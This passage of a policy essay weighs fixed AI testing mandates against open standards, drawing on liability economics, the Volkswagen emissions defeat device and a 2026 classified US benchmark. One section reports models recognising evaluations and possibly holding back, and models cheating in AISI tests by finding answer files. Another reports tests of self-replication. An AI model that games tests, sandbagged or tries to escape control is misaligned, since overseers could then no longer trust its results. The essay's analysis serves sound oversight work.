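A more serious difficulty is that developers hold most of the relevant knowledge, including what a stronger test would cost. A regulator writing a rule has to ask them, and they have a reason to recommend the tests they already run. Under a standard, each developer can use what it knows, but the eventual judge has to get the same information from a company that is defending itself. This makes both rules and standards more expensive. Under a standard, developers that keep their elicitation methods secret also duplicate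 one another's research, whereas under a good rule they all get the same answer.

The size of the possible harm creates another problem for standards that courts apply only after an accident. Developers test well under such a standard to avoid paying damages later, but a company worth $50 billion that causes $500 billion of damage can pay at most a tenth of it, so the threat of liability gives it too little reason to be careful. Precedent also works badly if a court can explain how much testing was enough only after a catastrophe. These are good arguments for having someone check the testing before release, but that person could apply either a rule or a standard.

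### Review before release and judgement after harm

Discussions of regulation often associate rules with advance approval and standards with lawsuits, but a legislature can combine them in other ways.

| | Review before release | Judgement after harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule** | An inspector checks that the developer made 100 attempts at each task in Test T | A court checks the records to see whether the developer made them |
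| **Standard** | A reviewer decides whether the testing was adequate for this model | A court decides what adequate testing would have been |

A reviewer who applies a standard before release settles its content after the developer has tested the model but before the public faces the risk. The duty is still a standard, because the developer had to plan its tests without knowing exactly how much effort was required. But if the reviewer finds the testing inadequate, the developer can do more before anyone uses the model to cause harm.

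Reviewing every release makes a standard more expensive. In the invented example, reviewing all releases instead of one in ten raises the cost per release to $3.5 million under the standard and $0.3 million under the rule, so the rule breaks even after 6 releases. If only one release in a hundred led to a review, the rule would take 43 releases to break even. But a reviewer who sees every release quickly builds up a body of decisions that lawsuits over rare disasters would take decades to produce. If the reviewer publishes them, the cost of predicting the standard should fall.

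#### What a regulator can learn from developers' choices

A regulator may also learn about compliance costs by letting developers act first. In *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014) model firms that each know their own compliance costs and a regulator that does not. Under a rule, the regulator sets the requirement using its initial estimate of those costs. Under a standard, firms choose their precautions first. The regulator observes these precautions and then sets one requirement for all firms, and those that fell short have to correct their work at additional cost.

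In one of the article's numerical examples, with its figures multiplied by 100, a firm that takes precautions produces a public benefit of 50. The precautions cost 10 for some firms and 100 for others, and changing course later costs 5. At the start, the regulator considers every share of low-cost firms equally likely. Requiring precautions from everyone would cost 55 per firm on average, which exceeds the benefit, so the best rule requires no precautions and produces no net benefit.

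Under the standard, low-cost firms take precautions immediately and high-cost firms wait. The regulator can then see how many firms of each type there are, and it requires precautions from everyone only if at least 55% have low costs. The average gain is 7.6 per firm after subtracting the cost of corrections. If the regulator starts with a better estimate of the share of low-cost firms, the gain falls to 4.6 because it has less to learn. This supports using a standard for AI testing while regulators know little about what thorough testing costs.

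The standard's advantage disappears when changing course costs more than precautions would cost a low-cost firm. All firms then make the same initial choice, so the regulator learns nothing from it, and the best rule does at least as well as the standard. For AI, how easily a developer can change course depends heavily on timing. Adding tests before a launch takes some money and time, but a developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them.

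The example also assumes many small firms, none of which can influence the requirement by its own behaviour. A single large firm has a reason to do little at first, because it knows the regulator will accept the low effort afterwards if corrections are costly enough. Kotowski and colleagues conclude that such a regulator would do better to commit to a rule in advance.

Frontier AI falls between these cases because it has a handful of large developers. One of them might finish a light test programme a week before an announced launch, and the regulator would then have to accept the testing or delay a product that many customers are waiting for. A regulator could avoid much of this pressure by reviewing the test plan before testing begins, when changes are still easy to make.

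### How developers respond to an uncertain standard

When a court will judge a developer's testing after harm has occurred, the developer has to decide how much to test without knowing how much the court will require. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell 1985) showed that this uncertainty can lead to too little care or too much.

Let *x* be the amount of risk that a developer leaves in place. Leaving more risk benefits the developer, for example by saving money on tests, and imposes an expected harm *L*(*x*) on others. The developer's benefit is *B*(*x*), and *F*(*x*) is the probability that a court will find it liable. If a liable developer pays for the whole harm, its expected profit is

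*P*(*x*) = *B*(*x*) − *F*(*x*)*L*(*x*).

The best level of risk for society, *x*\*, is the point at which a little more risk would add as much harm as benefit. At that point, the effect on the developer's profit of leaving slightly more risk is

[1 − *F*(*x*\*)]*L*′(*x*\*) − *F*′(*x*\*)*L*(*x*\*),

where the prime marks the rate at which a quantity changes as *x* rises. If the expression is positive, the developer gains by leaving more risk than it should, so it tests too little. If it is negative, the developer tests too much.

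The two terms describe opposing incentives. The developer may escape liability altogether, which gives it less reason to reduce the harm. But more testing improves its chance of escaping liability, so it may spend a lot on testing.

In a hypothetical case, expected harm is $100 million at the socially best level of testing, and another round of tests would cost $1 million and reduce expected harm by $1 million. The developer has a 40% chance of being liable, so the lower harm saves it only $0.4 million on average. If the extra round also reduces the chance of liability by one percentage point, the developer saves another $1 million (1% of $100 million). The total saving of $1.4 million exceeds the cost of the tests, so the developer tests more than is socially best. If the chance of liability falls by only 0.2 points, the total saving is $0.6 million and the developer tests too little. At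 0.6 points, the saving equals the cost, and the developer tests at the socially best level.

The way courts calculate damages can change this result. If a liable developer pays only for the additional harm its inadequate testing caused, one that narrowly fails the standard pays almost nothing. The second term then disappears, and uncertainty leads only to under-testing. Calfee and Craswell also found that a common remedy, dividing the damages by the probability of punishment, works only when courts calculate damages this way. In the invented case, this remedy would multiply damages by 2.5. If courts awarded damages for the whole harm and each round of tests reduced the chance of liability by one percentage point, the correct multiplier would be about 0.7, because the developer would already have a reason to test too much.

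With a fixed fine, the incentive to test depends instead on how much an extra round of testing reduces the chance of paying it. If each round reduces that chance by one percentage point, the fine in the invented case would have to be $100 million to make another $1 million of testing worthwhile. If a law combined an uncertain testing standard with a maximum fine of $1 million, the amount California sets for each violation of SB 53, the same extra round would save the developer only $10,000 in expected fines. The fine would then give the developer little reason to test thoroughly, though it might still do so for other reasons, such as its reputation.

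Some companies would accept a stricter rule to avoid this uncertainty. Scott Baker and Alex Raskolnikov report in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) that uncertainty hurts firms when larger departures from the law are more likely to attract enforcement. In their paper of the same title, they use this to explain why large, well-advised companies ask agencies to clarify vague standards and accept less favourable rules if those rules are clear. A developer's support for a fixed testing mandate is therefore weak evidence that the mandate is too lenient, though a regulator should still check.

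Rules can be uncertain too. Developers may disagree about whether attempts are "independent" if a model carries notes from one to the next. Johnston (1991), in *Uncertainty, Chaos, and the Torts Process*, argues that a rule with unclear boundaries still creates different incentives from an open balancing test, in which a court weighs all the circumstances. A few doubtful cases therefore don't necessarily remove the benefits of having a rule.

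### Starting with principles and adding rules later

If decisions under a standard accumulate, the law might become more precise without anyone planning it. Isaac Ehrlich and Richard Posner, in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974), treated precision as a choice lawmakers make by weighing its advantages and disadvantages. Precise law is more predictable and cheaper to apply, but it costs more to write, fits unusual cases badly and goes out of date sooner. In Johnston's summary of their view, law becomes more precise over the long term because social and technological complexity makes precision necessary and possible.

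Johnston doubts there is any such steady trend. Many areas of American law moved the other way, from clear rules to balancing tests. In Johnston's model, legal uncertainty changes how people behave, their behaviour changes which disputes reach the courts, and those disputes change the law. As a result, the law keeps moving from rules to balancing and back. A legislature that wants an open testing duty to become more specific should probably assign someone to make it so.

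Schuett and colleagues recommend a planned transition of this kind for frontier AI. They used a framework to consider the maximum level of detail that requirements should have for each of nine safety practices, including model evaluations, protecting model weights and preventing misuse, and who should specify those requirements. They advise policymakers to start mainly with high-level principles, have regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers comply, and urgently build up regulators' capacity. The approach would probably become more rule-based over time, though some requirements could be rules from the start.

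Schuett and colleagues base their advice on seven assumptions. The first two are that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, and that many safety practices are still immature. The next two are that developers are best placed to improve safety practices, but that their incentives differ from the public interest. The proposal therefore combines freedom for developers with close oversight, and a government that adopted only the freedom would not be following it. The remaining assumptions are that regulators have limited expertise and information, that they are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, and that developers can cope with legal uncertainty. Schuett and colleagues accept that more rules might be preferable if these assumptions are doubtful.

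The assumption about regulators' abilities is the most questionable. To recognise weak elicitation, an assessor has to know roughly what strong elicitation would have achieved, and someone who knows that could often write a reasonable minimum requirement. Assessors do have some advantages over rule writers, who have to choose numbers for models that don't exist yet. They can examine a particular model, read the records of failed attempts and compare several developers. But these advantages depend on access to the records and on staff who can interpret them. If either is missing, a crude rule that an ordinary inspector can check may produce better testing than a demanding principle that nobody can apply.

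Events since 2024, such as the twentyfold rise in AISI's token budget for hacking tasks, support the caution about setting numbers early. The proposal's distrust of developers' incentives also looks justified, because many developers had published nothing about elicitation.

It is much less clear that principles have made developers test well. The chapter recommends giving developers freedom under close oversight. California and New York give them the freedom without the close oversight, while the EU's Code of Practice comes closer to combining the two. None of these regimes offers a comparison with a fixed testing mandate, so there is no direct evidence that a rule would have done worse. The best-supported part of the chapter's advice is to combine an open duty with close oversight.

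The proposal also does not say when the standard should become a rule. Developers used to an open-ended duty may resist a stricter rule, and a busy regulator may never write one. A statute could require the regulator to decide at regular intervals which parts of the duty are ready to become rules. A practice might be ready when most developers use the same method and more effort no longer changes the results much. The regulator would also need to expect the new rule to last long enough to repay its cost. In the invented example, that means 30 releases for a rule that costs $20 million to add to an existing standard, and 8 for one that costs $5 million.

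## Writing the duty as a fixed list of tests

A fixed testing mandate is a rule that names the tests, the effort or the pass mark. It needs more than the two numbers in the fixed sample clause, because a developer could satisfy that clause with a model that refuses everything. A fuller mandate would also specify the version, who runs the test, what result counts as a pass and the date.

### What a statute can fix

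| Element | Possible wording | What an inspector could check | What the inspector would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named tests | "Run every task in Test T, version 3" | Whether the logs cover every task | Dangerous abilities that Test T does not measure |
| Attempts and computation | "100 attempts at each task, with 50 million tokens per attempt" | Logs and computing bills | Attempts wasted on a poor prompt or a broken tool |
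| Model version | "The final version, and a copy without safeguards" | Which weights the developer tested, and whether the copy refused | Whether the copy is as able as the original |
| Testers | "At least two people with five years' experience in network security" | Employment records and contracts | Whether they had time to find and remove obstacles |
| Pass mark | "The developer may release the model if it solves fewer than half of the tasks" | The score, recalculated from the logs | Whether a model just below the mark is safe |
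| Timing | "No more than 30 days before release" | Dates in the logs | What the model can do with tools added later |

To verify which version of the model was tested, an inspector can compare digital fingerprints of the tested and released models' weights, which are short codes that change if any weight changes. If the test used a copy without safeguards, the fingerprints usually won't match, because that copy usually has different weights. The inspector then has to rely on training records, or give both versions some harmless tasks and see whether they do equally well.

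Rules that fix when to test can leave a similar gap. If a rule requires a test only in the month before release, the developer may use the model internally for months before the test and improve the surrounding software after it. The rule can cover both by also requiring a test before internal use and another whenever the developer makes a listed change, though each addition makes the rule longer.

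The pass mark needs the most care. In a test for dangerous abilities, a low score is the good result, so chance can help a dangerous model pass. Suppose the law allows release if a model solves fewer than half of 71 tasks, with one attempt at each. A model with a 55% chance of solving each task should fail, but it will pass about 20% of the time. If the developer can run the whole test three times and submit the lowest score, the model's chance of passing rises to almost half. The rule therefore has to require developers to report every run.

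Lowering the pass mark to 40% would cut that model's chance of passing on a single run to under 1%. But a model with a 45% chance on each task, which the legislature meant to allow, would then fail about four times in five. Adding tasks would reduce both errors, but it would not solve the harder problem of showing that a model becomes dangerous at 50% rather than at 20% or 80%. Legislators have very little evidence on that, so the pass mark is the least suitable item to write into a statute.

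### The case for fixing them

Under a fixed mandate, all developers do the same work. Each developer now chooses its own number of attempts, so their published scores are hard to compare. A common number would make the scores comparable and keep careful developers from falling behind competitors that test less.

Enforcement is also cheap, because an inspector who finds 60 attempts in the logs instead of 100 needs no further judgement.

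The number also protects the developer's own testers. In the week before a launch, a manager can argue with them about whether the testing has been adequate, but can't argue that 60 attempts meet a requirement of 100. However, once the law sets a minimum, many companies will treat it as the target, and the testers will lose their best argument for making more than 100 attempts.

Finally, a fixed mandate takes the decision away from the company that profits from weak testing requirements. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) made this argument in 2026 in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, which calls for a "rules-based and enforceable" federal framework on the ground that those who might benefit from weak oversight cannot write the rules that bind them. ARI says that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their safety promises over the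 past two years, and that no outside requirement prevented them.

ARI also objects to government discretion. In June 2026, federal officials in effect limited how Anthropic could deploy its Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. ARI calls this a de facto licensing scheme and wants a clearly defined procedure for restricting a model instead.

The detailed proposal, ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, fixes much less than the phrase "rules-based" suggests. It would cover developers that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations, or begun to, and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The statute would list five areas of risk:

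- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- offensive hacking
- automated AI research
- harmful manipulation
- autonomy, including loss of control

The regulator could add areas but not remove any. For each area, a developer would have to explain how it tests for the risk, why its methods are sufficient, and what test results or behaviour would trigger a response.

The proposal names no tests, numbers of attempts or pass marks. A regulator would set the minimum requirements after developers first file their frameworks, and would review those requirements periodically. Developers would also report every quarter on how far they have automated their own research, with the measurement rules to be set in later rulemaking. ARI calls the minimum requirements "standards", but they would be rules wherever the regulator fixed their content before developers acted.

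This is probably the right division of labour. The argument against letting developers set their own safety bars is strong, but it is a reason to give the decision to someone else, and doesn't show that Congress should choose the number of attempts. An open duty with a competent government examiner would also answer that argument, and the proposal includes such an examiner, who would judge both whether each framework is adequate and whether the developer follows it.

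The proposal's provision against backsliding may give developers some reason to withhold better testing methods. The regulator could relax technical requirements as safety science advances, but could never accept a lower safety margin than in the previous cycle. It could also raise the minimum for everyone when one developer demonstrates a stronger measure. A developer that shows the regulator a better elicitation method could therefore make its own future testing more expensive. The proposed government examinations would reduce this problem if examiners can see methods that the developer has not published.

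### What happened to the car emissions test

Fixed tests go out of date, but even current ones can fail because the people being tested learn what the tests measure. Car emissions testing is the best-documented example.

Until 2017, the European Union approved new cars using a laboratory test called the New European Driving Cycle. A car on rollers followed a published pattern of speeds for about 20 minutes. The procedure was the same for every manufacturer, and an inspector could easily check it. Manufacturers could also prepare for it by starting with a fully charged battery, choosing favourable tyres and testing near the warm end of the permitted temperature range. They could also declare a carbon dioxide figure up to 4% below the measured one.

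The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, compared official laboratory figures with fuel use on the road. Real carbon dioxide emissions from new cars were about 9% above the official figures in 2001 and about 42% above them in 2015. Over those years the official average fell from about 170 to 120 grams per kilometre, or roughly 30%. Adjusted for the gap, it fell from about 185 to 170 grams, or only 8%, so most of the reduction measured in the laboratory did not occur on the road.

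The pattern was similar for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Between 2000 and 2014, the EU cut the limit for diesel cars by 84%, from 0.50 to 0.08 grams per kilometre. The ICCT estimated that emissions on the road fell by only about 40%, and that the newest diesel cars emitted about seven times the limit on average.

Volkswagen went further and installed software that recognised a laboratory test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and the running time of the engine. The software switched on the full emission controls during the test and reduced them on the road. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, which made the case public in September 2015, some models emitted up to 40 times the American limit in normal driving. The company admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Both American and European law already prohibited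 such devices, but an inspector who only repeated the laboratory test would have measured low emissions every time. Researchers at West Virginia University, working with the ICCT, found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable emissions-testing equipment on board.

The EU then added a road test. From September 2017, new models also had to meet limits for nitrogen oxides and particles in normal traffic, on a drive of 90 to 120 minutes through towns, countryside and motorways. The rule still fixed the length of the drive, the mix of roads and the permitted weather, but not the exact pattern of speeds. This more realistic test came with a looser limit. At first, cars could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, partly because portable instruments are less precise.

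The official figure for carbon dioxide still comes from a laboratory, although the EU adopted a more demanding test cycle at the same time. The ICCT found that the gap between official and real-world emissions for new cars in Germany grew again under the new cycle, from about 8% in 2018 to about 14% in 2022. The better fixed test helped, but manufacturers seem to have begun adapting to it too.

### Models that have seen the test or recognise it

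An AI model can learn a test without anyone intending it. Researchers publish a set of questions, people discuss the answers online, and developers collect those pages as training data. Studies in 2025 and 2026 still found that models had memorised items from public tests, or did better on them than on new items of the same difficulty. Developers can search their training data for exact copies, but paraphrases and translations are much harder to find.

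For dangerous abilities, leaked answers usually raise the score, so they make a model look more dangerous than it is. That error harms the developer but is fairly safe for the public. It is worse if a developer trains its model to refuse or fail the items in Test T but leaves the underlying ability intact. This could happen without bad faith, if a safety team uses a public test to measure its progress and keeps adjusting the model until the score falls. The model would then pass under the fixed clause, much as the car tested clean in the laboratory.

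Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognised the test, but language models can do this without being programmed to, because test tasks often look artificial. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

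A model that wonders whether it is in a test may still do its best, so the 96% doesn't measure how often results mislead. Some evidence suggests that the suspicion can affect what models do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2, in which readings of the model's internal state linked its awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. As cheema objects, Anthropic gave little indication of the size or direction of the effect on behaviour. An assessor therefore can't simply correct the score for it.

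If a model fails every task in a fixed test, the score can't show whether it lacked the ability or recognised the test and held back. A drafter could require developers to run some tasks in two versions, one plainly artificial and one disguised as ordinary work, and to report the difference in scores. A large difference would show that the score is unreliable, but a small one would prove less, because the model may have recognised both as tests.

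Models can also distort results by cheating. AISI has found models trying to cheat in its evaluations and treats its counts of these attempts as lower bounds because its monitoring may miss some. An inspector who sees only the final score can't tell a solved task from one where the model found the answer file, so a rule that relies on scores should also require someone to read the records of the runs.

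### Keeping the tests secret or changing them

If nobody outside the regulator has seen the tasks, a developer can't train on them, deliberately or by accident. In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a platform that will grade models in selected areas on "exclusive data" (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). This could reduce leakage if the data stays out of circulation.

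Secret tests become less secret with use, however, because a developer can record any tasks the regulator sends to a model on the developer's servers. The regulator can prevent this by running the model on its own machines, but then it has to protect a copy of the model's very valuable weights.

Another option is to change the tasks for each release. Suppose a regulator draws 50 tasks at random from a collection of 500 each time, and every task it uses leaks. About 65% of the collection will have leaked after 10 releases, and about 88% after 20. The regulator therefore has to keep writing new tasks, which is expensive when each one takes a specialist several days. It also has to show that this year's tasks are as hard as last year's, or a fixed pass mark will become easier or harder to reach.

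Neither remedy does much to prevent a model from recognizing that it is being tested. A model can detect that a company network contains no real employees even if it has never seen the task before. For cars, testing in conditions close to ordinary use helped most. For AI, that means using realistic tasks and continuing to check models after release, but a developer can't safely let a model attempt a real attack to see whether it succeeds.

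### The classified benchmark of June 2026

The most important secret test so far comes from the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. The order gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, sets the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

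The benchmark determines which models the programme covers, but the order sets no pass mark for release. Under a voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, an earlier draft would have allowed 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14. The White House text states that nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

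The benchmark and the framework were due on 1 August. Two days later, an official said that the framework was complete, but the administration would not disclose its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Although the order classifies only the benchmarking process, the official said the government doesn't have to broadcast everything that is unclassified.

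*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that staff reviewed the framework on 4 August with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. People briefed on the meetings described the contents to reporters. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) says that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but doesn't clearly define either term. It excludes open models, even though developers can't recall them after release. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the public release, which makes the results more relevant but leaves less time to act on them. Companies that were not invited did not learn what the framework contained.

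Later reports added little about the test itself. In mid-August the administration had still not identified the models likely to fall under the framework or said when testing would begin, according to *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (Campus Technology, 2026). At the end of the month, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News).

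The reviews may be less voluntary than the order suggests. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported on 6 December that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", though it looks to him like smart, proactive thinking. He does not say what legal power the government used to reject or pull back the models. According to Forlini, the government had used export controls in June to take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market until the company strengthened their security.

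Some secrecy is easy to defend, because a realistic hacking task can reveal which weaknesses an intelligence agency knows about, and developers could train on it if it were published. But a secret threshold gives up several of the advantages of a rule. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the threshold. Another law firm, Latham & Watkins, advises companies in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) to expect to have to ask the government. A developer planning its work is then in much the same position as under a standard, even though the threshold is already fixed. The right to ask gives some notice, at least to companies with access to the officials. A binding duty with a secret threshold would also face a legal challenge for lack of fair notice.

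Outside scrutiny suffers more. Ropes & Gray notes that the criteria will not go through the public notice and comment usual for federal requirements. So researchers can't check how well the benchmark brings out what models can do. If the NSA set too small a token budget, it could miss dangerous abilities, and nobody outside the government would be able to object. The EU's approach is more open. Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom* describes a commitment to base risk thresholds on peer-reviewed science and to push researchers to publish their methods.

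The government could keep its current tasks secret and still publish the token budget, the number of attempts, the version of the model it tests, its scoring method and how often it changes tasks. It could also release old tasks once they are no longer sensitive. Outsiders could then judge how hard the testers tried. They would still have to trust the government on whether the current tasks resemble real attacks, unless it let independent specialists with security clearance examine them.

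## How fixed test requirements go out of date and how they are revised

A fixed testing mandate, whether its tasks are public or secret, reflects what testers knew when it was written. Models may later score so well that the test no longer distinguishes between them, in which case it needs harder tasks. People may find better ways to elicit abilities, in which case the mandate needs to require more elicitation effort. Models may also develop dangerous abilities that the mandate doesn't cover, in which case it needs new tests. A regulator that can make only one of these changes can't keep the mandate current.

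### Tests that become too easy

A test can rank models only while they still fail some of it. AISI estimates models' hacking ability in human working time, using a measure it calls time horizons. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in its suite, which take an expert up to 12 hours, even with the old limit of 2.5 million tokens, so AISI couldn't tell how long a task would have to be before these models began to fail. Without the limit, AISI said, success rates were "so high that time horizons become impossible to calculate", according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*.

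Harder tests help for a while. AISI built two simulated networks, one requiring a 32-step attack on a company and the other a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Its paper *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on them, the latest from February 2026. By June, McFadyen and colleagues had reported that a version of Mythos Preview completed both attacks from start to finish.

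When a test for dangerous abilities becomes too easy, every new model reaches the threshold and its developer has to treat it as dangerous. This error is at first on the safe side, but the regulator can no longer tell from the test whether this year's model is more dangerous than last year's. If reaching the threshold blocks release, the rule becomes a ban on all capable models. Developers will then press for a higher threshold, and the test can't show whether a higher one would be safe.

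### Prescribed effort that becomes too weak

Outdated elicitation is more dangerous because it makes scores too low. A developer can run the prescribed test in full, report the result honestly and still miss an ability that an attacker could elicit with newer methods. Researchers had described the problem by 2024. According to *Frontier Lag*, the evaluation group Apollo Research observed that models that fail given only a plain question often succeed with tools and better supporting software.

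Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, measured how much an attacker could gain without a better model or outside help. They took an open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, and tried five improvements. Four of them left the model's weights unchanged:

- more attempts at each task
- more rounds of interaction within an attempt
- prompts that the model rewrote after each failure
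- a work process that the model redesigned after trying it on practice tasks

The fifth was to train the model on its own successful solutions. Eight hours of computation on one advanced chip raised the score on 36 hacking tasks from a high school competition by more than 40% in relative terms, so a model that had solved half of the tasks would then solve at least 70%. The tasks were easy and the model was well behind the frontier, so the figure may not carry over to current models. But the result shows that testing under a rule that fixes the prompt and the software can miss a large improvement that takes little computation.

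Newer models also make better use of large budgets, so even a carefully chosen budget can become too low. McFadyen and colleagues tested six models from three successive generations with the same software and instructions, running each model five independent times on each task under each condition. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, from 2025, stopped improving at fairly modest budgets, while the later ones generally continued to improve. A required budget set at the point where the 2025 models levelled off would have been sensible for those models but too low for the later ones.

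The best way to divide a token budget also changed. The researchers compared one long run with ten short runs that used the same total number of tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten short runs raised the average score from 42% to 61%, but newer models benefited less. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. The FrontierMath sample had only 12 tasks, so the exact differences are uncertain. Still, a rule that requires many short attempts could plausibly suit one generation of models and understate the abilities of the next.

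Adding computation eventually brings smaller gains. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All of them kept improving, but each tenfold increase eventually added less. At the largest budgets, using the same tokens for fresh independent attempts would have helped more than continuing a run. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model used up its tokens on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, yet a much larger budget hardly raised its score. The model seems to have used the extra tokens unproductively.

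How soon a fixed token limit needs revising also depends on where it is first set. Scores on software engineering tests hardly rise with budgets larger than those evaluators already use, but The Decoder, reporting on AISI's research, gives a gain of about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. A rule that set the limit at 1 million tokens would have missed that gain, while a limit of 10 million would have needed little revision.

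A rule could go out of date more slowly in this respect if it required results at several budgets instead of one, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the regulator can see that the test stopped too early. The regulator still couldn't tell from these results how much a better prompt or tool would have raised the score.

### Abilities missing from the list

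A fixed list of required tests can quickly need a new entry. AISI tests whether models can copy themselves to other computers, and it reports that success rates rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. A statute written in 2023 that named only tests for hacking and biological weapons would not have required anyone to measure this. AISI's tests cover skills that a model would need to escape human control and don't show that any model would try. Still, a regulator would want to know about such a large rise before the success rate reached 60%.

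The definition of which models need testing can also go out of date. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That year OpenAI released o1, which gained much of its ability from new training methods and from reasoning for longer before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that o1-mini, a smaller version of o1, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold. They add that a developer can run dozens of small models together, and that the system may be as dangerous as one large model.

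Putting more effort into the listed tests would not reveal an ability they don't cover. The open-ended testing that the EU's Code of Practice requires is a better safeguard. A statute can also let the regulator add subjects to the list without new legislation, as ARI proposes.

### How a $1,000 attacker becomes a $6 attacker

The rate at which AI prices fall gives an estimate of how fast a fixed test requirement weakens. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, 2026), Roodman and Bye tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell about 13-fold a year.

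Suppose that a regulator finds out what an attacker could achieve with $1,000 of computation and builds a test around that level of performance. After two years, the same performance costs

$1,000 ÷ 13² = $1,000 ÷ 169 ≈ $6.

The test was meant to imitate an attacker with $1,000 but now imitates one with $6, so an attacker with $1,000 can do far more than the test measures.

This calculation rests on four assumptions. The rule must fix a level of performance, since a rule that fixes a number of tokens goes out of date at a different rate. The attacker must be able to switch to newer and cheaper models, because much of the fall comes from better models replacing older ones. Computation must be the attacker's main expense, which is more plausible for hacking than for a biological weapon, where laboratory work also costs money. The trend must also hold for the danger in question, but none of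 the five benchmarks measures the ability to carry out an attack.

The rate also varies. Roodman and Bye found that prices fell by a factor of 7 to 10 a year for games and 16 to 19 a year for mathematics. Prices fell fastest just after models first reached a given score, by a factor of 75 a year, but two years later the decline had slowed to a factor of 4.7 a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a much lower estimate for AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, of a factor of 3.23 a year.

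Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, challenges the size of the fall more directly. Using about 21,000 posted prices, Zhu estimates that the quality-adjusted price of AI fell by only about half in a year. The price per completed task stopped falling because newer models used more tokens, which cancelled out the lower price per token.

| Estimate | Fall in cost per year | Cost after two years of what $1,000 first bought |
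|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye, fastest mathematics benchmark | 19 times | $3 |
| Roodman and Bye, overall | 13 times | $6 |
| Roodman and Bye, slowest game | 7 times | $20 |
| *The Price of Progress*, AIME 2024 | 3.23 times | $96 |
| Zhu, adjusted for quality | 2.1 times | $232 |
| Zhu, per completed task | None | $1,000 |

Zhu measures the prices buyers face across the market, while Roodman and Bye look for the cheapest way to reach a fixed score. An attacker would also look for the cheapest way, so Roodman and Bye's method fits the example better. But a real attack is a long task with many steps, and Zhu's result is a reason not to apply prices from short questions to long tasks. The $6 figure is best read as a scenario in which an attack gets cheaper as fast as the benchmarks did. A regulator should measure the price of the relevant attack before relying on any of these rates.

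### How US drug law dropped its animal-testing requirement

In 1937, more than 100 Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that contained a poisonous solvent and that its maker had not tested for safety. Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. The Act called for "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable", which is a standard. Animal tests were the obvious way to meet it, and a 1962 amendment named them explicitly, requiring manufacturers to report on "preclinical tests (including tests on animals)" before trying a drug on people.

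Those words remained in the statute for 60 years, while researchers learned to test drugs on human cells in small devices called organ chips and to predict some of the drugs' effects by computer. A company that relied on these methods alone risked a refusal from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whatever their scientific merits. The FDA Modernization Act 2.0, which President Biden signed in December 2022, replaced the old phrase with "nonclinical tests" and listed cell-based tests, organ chips and computer models alongside animal tests.

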